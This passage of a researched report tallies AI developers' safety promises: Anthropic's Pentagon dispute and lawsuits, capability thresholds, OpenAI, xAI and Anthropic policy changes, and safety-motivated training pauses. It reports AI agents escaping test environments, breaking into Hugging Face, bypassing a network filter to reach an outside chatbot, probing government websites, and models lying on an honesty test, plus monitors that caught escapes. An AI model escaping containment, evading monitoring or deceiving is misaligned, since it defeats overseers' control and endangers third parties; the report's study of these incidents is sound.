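In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and the surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

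The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and its internal policies limited fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that people had to trust the military to do the right thing. This is a reasonable objection to a private company overruling an elected government, but the Pentagon can rewrite an internal policy on its own, while it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract.

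On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new wording. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

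The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic in March. It then cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The direct loss, up to $200 million over two years, was modest for a company valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public that November. The designation was a much greater threat. Anthropic told the court it could cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Anthropic refused, so the company knew it was risking far more than one contract.

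OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Gizmodo quoted Sam Altman as suggesting that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did".

### Two courts and two designations

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026 and has won one and lost the other. The early rulings were also split. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, and the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*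 (2026) reported.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. It had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

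The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Its decision depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that its good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

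Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberate and deceptive interference, not a restriction that a supplier openly writes into its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Any developer that limits military use could now face the penalty that Anthropic did.

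Both rulings currently stand. Lin's order blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

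Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which repeats his CNBC interview. The limits he described are much broader than the two disputed in the court record.

### Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran

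Anthropic's refusal did not mean it opposed military AI. The US military reportedly used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after Trump's order, it used Claude again in the attack on Iran, for intelligence work, target selection and battlefield simulations, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in AllSides' *US military reportedly used Claude in Iran strikes despite Trump's ban* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* called this use part of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

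Anthropic replies that the reported use crossed neither of its red lines. After the Venezuelan operation, it said it had found no violations of its usage policy. Its argument fits the wording of the prohibitions, because a person who approves each strike is supervising the weapon, even if Claude suggested the target.

Critics object that the red line is too narrow. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, pointed out in Scientific American that a system can produce huge lists of targets for a human operator to approve. Such a system largely automates the choice of targets but falls outside the strict definition. If the operator has only seconds for each name, human approval adds very little protection. Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise covers much less than many people assumed.

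Anthropic also has few ways to know whether the military stayed within the limits. The California court found that the two restrictions are purely contractual, that Anthropic cannot enforce them technically, and that it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The government version of Claude records risk scores for requests, but Anthropic can't see them, so its statement about Venezuela must have relied largely on what its partners and customers told it.

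### Cutting off powerful customers

Suppliers sometimes enforce their terms against important customers. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, though it continued its other work with the Israeli military. Microsoft had found no evidence of a violation in an earlier review, and acted only after the Guardian's report.

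That same month Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China or other places where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever those companies operate. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. But the restriction also hurt rival developers. The tally doesn't include it because it was a new rule.

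### The tallies

Rules that developers enforce on customers:

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on serious misuse once found (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcing usage rules across all customers (the same two) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Applying the ban on mass surveillance to Unit 8200 (Microsoft) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
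| Holding the military to the two red lines in Venezuela and Iran (Anthropic) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are each counted once for acting on misuse, because they choose which cases to publish. Counting every published case would add dozens of successes but none of the cases they missed or handled badly.

Limits that developers place on their own business:

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Broken | Withdrawn | Unverifiable |
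|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on military or weapons work (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wider restrictions on government customers (Anthropic, from 2024) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two red lines when the Pentagon demanded their removal (Anthropic, 2026) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits in the 2026 classified agreement (OpenAI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Meta's is the least clear of the three withdrawn bans, because the company exempted the United States and its partners but kept the ban for everyone else. Google's code covers only its deletion of the pledge in 2025, not whether the company had honoured it before then. OpenAI says its agreement contains limits similar to Anthropic's, but outsiders can't see how the military uses the company's models on classified systems.

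## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Unlike usage rules, which restrict a developer's customers, capability thresholds restrict the developer itself. The developer usually judges whether its own model has reached a threshold, so it partly controls whether it has to apply the safeguards it promised.

### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new chatbot would raise the baseline and make the next one look less dangerous.

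OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do. It starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts. It treats every result as a lower bound on the model's abilities because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

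A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, interprets the results by making a "holistic judgment" based on both the scores and the quality of the tests. If it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They choose safeguards against each one and measure how well those work. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, objected that OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

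The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did the underlying work, in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

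Other developers follow similar steps but differ in what they promise and who decides. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025. The companies have since updated some of them.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | What the developer must do | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
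| OpenAI (April 2025, rewrite announced August 2026) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | Justify its safeguards before general release | A corporate body whose independence from executives is unclear |
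| Meta | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | Senior decision-makers |
| xAI | Lies at least half the time on the MASK honesty test | Not deploy the model | No clear procedure |

xAI was the only one of the five whose framework had no condition for halting development.

### The safeguards developers activated

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the model was well below the weapons threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic explains why this was difficult. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the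 time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

Besides the security standard, ASL-3 included a deployment standard against misuse. To meet it, Anthropic installed classifiers that check requests and answers for weapons content and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. It also added a bounty for jailbreaks, monitoring, and exemptions for trusted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. Before the launch, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, had reported that such classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic later described the overall burden of ASL-3 as "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

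OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. It treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating required strong security and protection against misuse before release. OpenAI added a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a slower model that judged whether the answers were dangerous. These safeguards mainly burdened biologists, whose legitimate questions can look like an attacker's. OpenAI later offered vetted life-science researchers less restricted access.

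In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It monitored requests for signs of attacks, sent suspicious ones to an older model, and let security professionals apply for trusted access. Legitimate security researchers therefore had to identify themselves or risk getting a weaker model. People disagree about whether OpenAI did everything it had promised for this model.

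GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the full hacking ability to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

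The Critical level also requires safeguards during development, because a model with these skills could attack systems before its release. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026) and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it moves to the public.

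Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports how OpenAI's monitoring performed in two cases. In the first, OpenAI replayed the activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. The second case was a real containment failure in September, when a model reached the internet during training through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

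### Did OpenAI halt Astra's development when it should have?

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard at the time and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI was late in updating its framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Constantin reported the same day that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. By then the company had paused some of its training but allowed other work on Astra to continue under tighter controls.

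OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise because it classed Astra as Critical only on 1 September, in the same post that described the safeguards required at that level. A critic can reply that Astra had these abilities before OpenAI announced them. If it had them in July or early August, OpenAI should have stopped all work on it until it had specified the safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because they don't know when Astra crossed the threshold or when OpenAI settled on the safeguards internally.

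### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had already made its judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the dispute is over what that judgement required. The framework's table of consequences for High cybersecurity ability includes a requirement that OpenAI have strong safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The next column explains the risk, describing a model that could get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

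OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. Its defence is that the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The explanation of the risk gives this defence some support, but the requirement itself does not make autonomy a condition.

The critics have the better argument. The early critique of the framework noted the special treatment of cybersecurity long before the dispute, so the link to misalignment was clear to at least one outside reader. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, then, it could avoid the requirement for as long as it lacked a good test. For hacking ability, by contrast, it assumed the worst because it could not rule it out.

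The dispute concerns OpenAI's internal use of the model more than its public release, because the safeguards in question applied to internal deployment. OpenAI said at launch that its Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Outsiders don't know whether that use was "large-scale". OpenAI could argue that it wasn't, though the company relied on a different defence.

### xAI's honesty limit

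xAI's threshold needs much less interpretation. MASK is a public test, and anyone with access to a model can run it and compare the score with the limit of 50%. The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 was therefore not about its score of 71.9% but about xAI's claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher answers that the danger the limit addresses, loss of control, is arguably greater in models that act on their own, as coding models do. xAI had left itself some room, since METR quotes its framework as covering thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". But it had also made the limit a condition of deployment without exempting coding models.

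xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is the share of answers in which the model lied, and so falls just under the limit. xAI kept its promise as written. The margin means little, however. The public version of MASK has about 1,000 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A model that lied exactly half the time would score 49% or lower in roughly a quarter of runs.

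A numerical limit makes a breach easy to see, but the developer also knows exactly how little improvement is enough to meet it. xAI could have set the limit at 50% and required a score several points below it, much as engineers add a safety margin to a load limit.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone.

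The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for the more dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team needs to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. The company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Under the old policy, it would have had to reach an acceptable level of risk before continuing.

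Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. The thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and RAND had judged its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

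Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky cited the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because crossing certain thresholds would have forced a slowdown that was very damaging to Anthropic while its competitors kept building.

Karnofsky is right that a rule that penalizes honest test results encourages people to produce different ones. But without the penalty, there is much less reason to run the test. After a finding that once required it to stop, Anthropic now has to explain in a report why it is continuing. Kaplan's argument also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors but made the pledge anyway. Anthropic says it had hoped that other developers and governments would have adopted similar rules by the time it reached the harder thresholds.

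The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the industry of moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Gallagher accepts part of Anthropic's account. She thinks the policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

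Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show an unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals GovAI describes as "no hard commitments". By April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals, including launching research projects on stronger security. Outsiders can check the new promises more easily than the old one, but none of them obliges Anthropic to stop.

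### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has retained a conditional promise to delay. It will hold back development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

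Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic uses only for models that cross its threshold for automated research. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles and Anthropic can plausibly attribute the doubling to automation. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

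Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that a model has not crossed it if AI is speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic reasons that such progress would probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. The threshold describes runaway self-improvement fairly, but it is very demanding as a trigger for delay, because Anthropic could automate much of its research without reaching it. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

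OpenAI starts from the opposite position. It must apply its safeguards in full unless another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only after it rigorously confirms the other developer's release and concludes that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor. Before the April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

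OpenAI's clause is stronger because its safeguards stay in place unless the company proves its case for relaxing them. Anthropic is obliged to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and competitors rarely publish enough to provide that evidence.

Google and Meta have similar exceptions. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's exception is part of the threshold itself. Its most serious level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that repeats what a competitor's product already makes possible may never count. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, so competitors' later products don't shift its threshold in this way.

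### Anthropic's second framework

SB 53 could have made Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding, but Anthropic chose to comply with the law through a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher reports that this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law did not prevent this because the pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was voluntary.

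Anthropic uses separate documents where the law differs from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the gravest risks, and its definition of catastrophic risk differs from the legal one. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. Companies have good reason to write legal commitments cautiously, since failing to meet an ambitious one could be a violation.

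This arrangement leaves the law weakest where the companies promise the most. Gallagher doubts that an audit would help, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework.

### Can a developer break a threshold it judges itself?

Some threshold commitments are nearly impossible to break as written. Anthropic will consider its research threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so its commitment applies only once the company makes that determination. If it never does, it can't break the commitment, whatever its model can do. Before version 3.0 of its policy, uncertainty about whether a model had reached the threshold counted against releasing it.

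On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

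Developers can still break such promises in ways outsiders can identify. They can decide that a model has crossed a threshold and then omit the required safeguard, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. They can fail to meet a numerical limit, as xAI did, or skip the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days past its policy's three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months.

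That report is evidence that a company can judge itself to be in breach, though the faults it admitted were small. A wrong judgement made in good faith, or slightly distorted by pressure, is a harder case, because outsiders could prove it only with their own tests or the company's internal records. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Gallagher proposes following financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that companies must meet. The policy analyst Dean Ball replies that AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define good standards. Even if he is right, someone other than the developer could still check whether it had met its own standards.

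### The tally

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Withdrawn | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse when a model first reached a level (Anthropic once, OpenAI three times) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards against misalignment for a High cyber model (OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halting development of a Critical model until safeguards are specified (OpenAI, Astra) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
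| No release at or above 50% on MASK (xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 Thinking) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing every three months (Anthropic, 2024) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pausing at a threshold whatever competitors do (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first row records whether the developer put safeguards in place, not whether they were sufficient, because only the developer has judged that. It counts each level once, because counting every later model released under the same safeguards would add many kept promises that required little new work.

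Under OpenAI's reading of its framework, the promise in the second row did not apply, so that row would be removed. The last row is based on the Future of Life Institute's finding that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. OpenAI's pledge is the least clear case, because the company kept its rule for Critical models but added an exception. Anthropic's pledge counts as withdrawn only if the company was right that none of its models had yet crossed a threshold requiring safeguards it could not meet.

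## Releases and training runs delayed on safety grounds

Developers still hold models back, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause at a threshold. Between 2019 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta delayed, restricted, paused or cancelled a release or a training run at least twelve times and gave safety as the reason. In most of these cases the company had never promised to do so.

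### A test for costly restraint

Safety is a convenient explanation for a delay. A company whose model is late because it performs badly, or because there aren't enough chips to run it, would much rather have a reputation for caution. Six questions help to tell restraint from an excuse:

- Had the developer promised beforehand to hold back in these circumstances?
- What did it hold back: a training run, internal use or public release?
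- How long did the delay last?
- What did it cost?
- Who besides the developer can confirm the reason?
- What else could explain the delay, such as a shortage of computing power, poor quality or a wish for publicity?

A delay is a sacrifice when the developer gives up something such as sales, training progress or a lead over its competitors. It loses little by postponing a launch if customers keep paying for the previous model and no rival has a better one. The loss that matters is the one the company could expect when it decided, since a delay that later earned good publicity may still have been a gamble.

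A company's own explanation for a delay is weak evidence of its motives. Statements in a stock market filing are stronger evidence because investors can sue over false ones. Testimony from employees or evaluators who saw the decision being made is also stronger.

The test excludes government-imposed restraint. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Amodei had explained to officials why he saw no need to withdraw the model. Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, so counting the shutdown would credit the company with the government's caution.

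In the table, pretraining means the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later.

| Case | What the developer held back | How long | Promised beforehand | Cost | Outside confirmation of the reason | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The largest version | Nearly 9 months | No | Small | None | Publicity |
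| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022–23) | The whole model | About 7 months | No | Some months of sales | Outside testers saw part of the work | Ordinary product development |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | General access | At least a year | No | Sales of one product | None | Legal risk |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI, 2025) | The weights | About 3 weeks | No | Small | Outside experts reviewed the tests | A strong rival |
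| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | General access | 2 to 4 months | No | Part of a lead of several months | Partners saw its hacking ability | Shortage of computing power |
| OpenAI's August pauses (2026) | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks or more | Partly | Training time | METR and Redwood studied the attack behind them | Repairs |
| Anthropic's training environments (2026) | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | No | Training time | None | Repairs |
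| Muse (Meta, 2026) | A launch | Unclear | No | Unclear | None | Quality |
| OpenAI's September pause (2026) | Training and tool use of its best models | No end date | Yes | Training time | None | Legal pressure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Public release | No end date | Yes | A flagship launch | OpenAI's researchers | Legal pressure |
| Postponed launches (Anthropic, 2026) | General release of some models | No end date | Unclear | High, according to Amodei | None | Shortage of computing power |
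| Next Claude model (Anthropic, 2026) | Start of pretraining | At least 6 weeks | No | Disputed | Stock market filing | Training schedule |

### Early delays at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had predicted, but not promised, in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published. GPT-2 was a research project with no customers, so OpenAI gave up little by delaying it. Critics accused the company of using fear to get attention.

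OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned, with help from outside experts. The same work made GPT-4 more accurate and useful, so it is impossible to say how much of the wait was for safety. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since February, so the public got the model before its official release.

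Voice Engine, OpenAI's tool for copying a voice from a 15-second recording, is a clearer case of a release delayed on safety grounds. In March 2024 OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners, citing the danger of impersonation, and a year later TechCrunch reported that it still had no wider release. Other companies sold similar tools during that time, so OpenAI gave up sales, though it also avoided lawsuits over copied voices.

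On 11 July 2025, days before the planned launch, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He said the company needed to run more safety tests because weights can't be recalled once they are public. OpenAI then trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, concluded that even this copy stayed below its High threshold, and released the model on 5 August. The tests fit the stated reason well, but OpenAI may also have wanted time to compete with Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model on the day of the postponement. OpenAI had also postponed the model in June, for reasons unrelated to safety.

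### Claude Mythos

Anthropic probably gave up more by restricting the release of Claude Mythos than developers did in any of these cases. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, a small group of partners used them for cyber defence. He wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

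Four months slightly overstates the restriction, because developers normally need some weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April. Only the two months between April and June clearly go beyond normal practice. Serving a few partners would also have taken far less computing power than serving the public, so a shortage of chips would have been a reason for the same decision.

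The safety reason is still credible. Anthropic's partners could see how well the model found flaws, and an ordinary shortage would have given Anthropic no reason to choose cyber defenders as its first users. Anthropic says that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the head start was valuable both to Anthropic and to the defenders who used it.

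Anthropic had not promised to hold Mythos back. Its scaling policy concentrates on weapons and automated research, and set no threshold for hacking ability that would have required it to.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI had to do under its promise to halt development at the Critical level, because they don't know when Astra reached that level.

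Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated training settings, for several weeks that summer. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* lists the pause among the steps Anthropic disclosed to investors in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO).

OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to stop some work after their incidents whatever their attitude to safety. A developer deserves less credit for stopping after an accident than for stopping at a warning sign beforehand. But both companies also chose how much to stop. OpenAI could have repaired the test environment that its agents escaped from without stopping its training runs.

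Mark Zuckerberg's account of Meta's delay is the least supported of all. In September he said Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and a voluntary delay by Meta helped his argument. Meta could also have delayed the model because it was not good enough yet.

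OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI's safeguards for developing a Critical model had failed, and stopping the work was the right response under its own rules.

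### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

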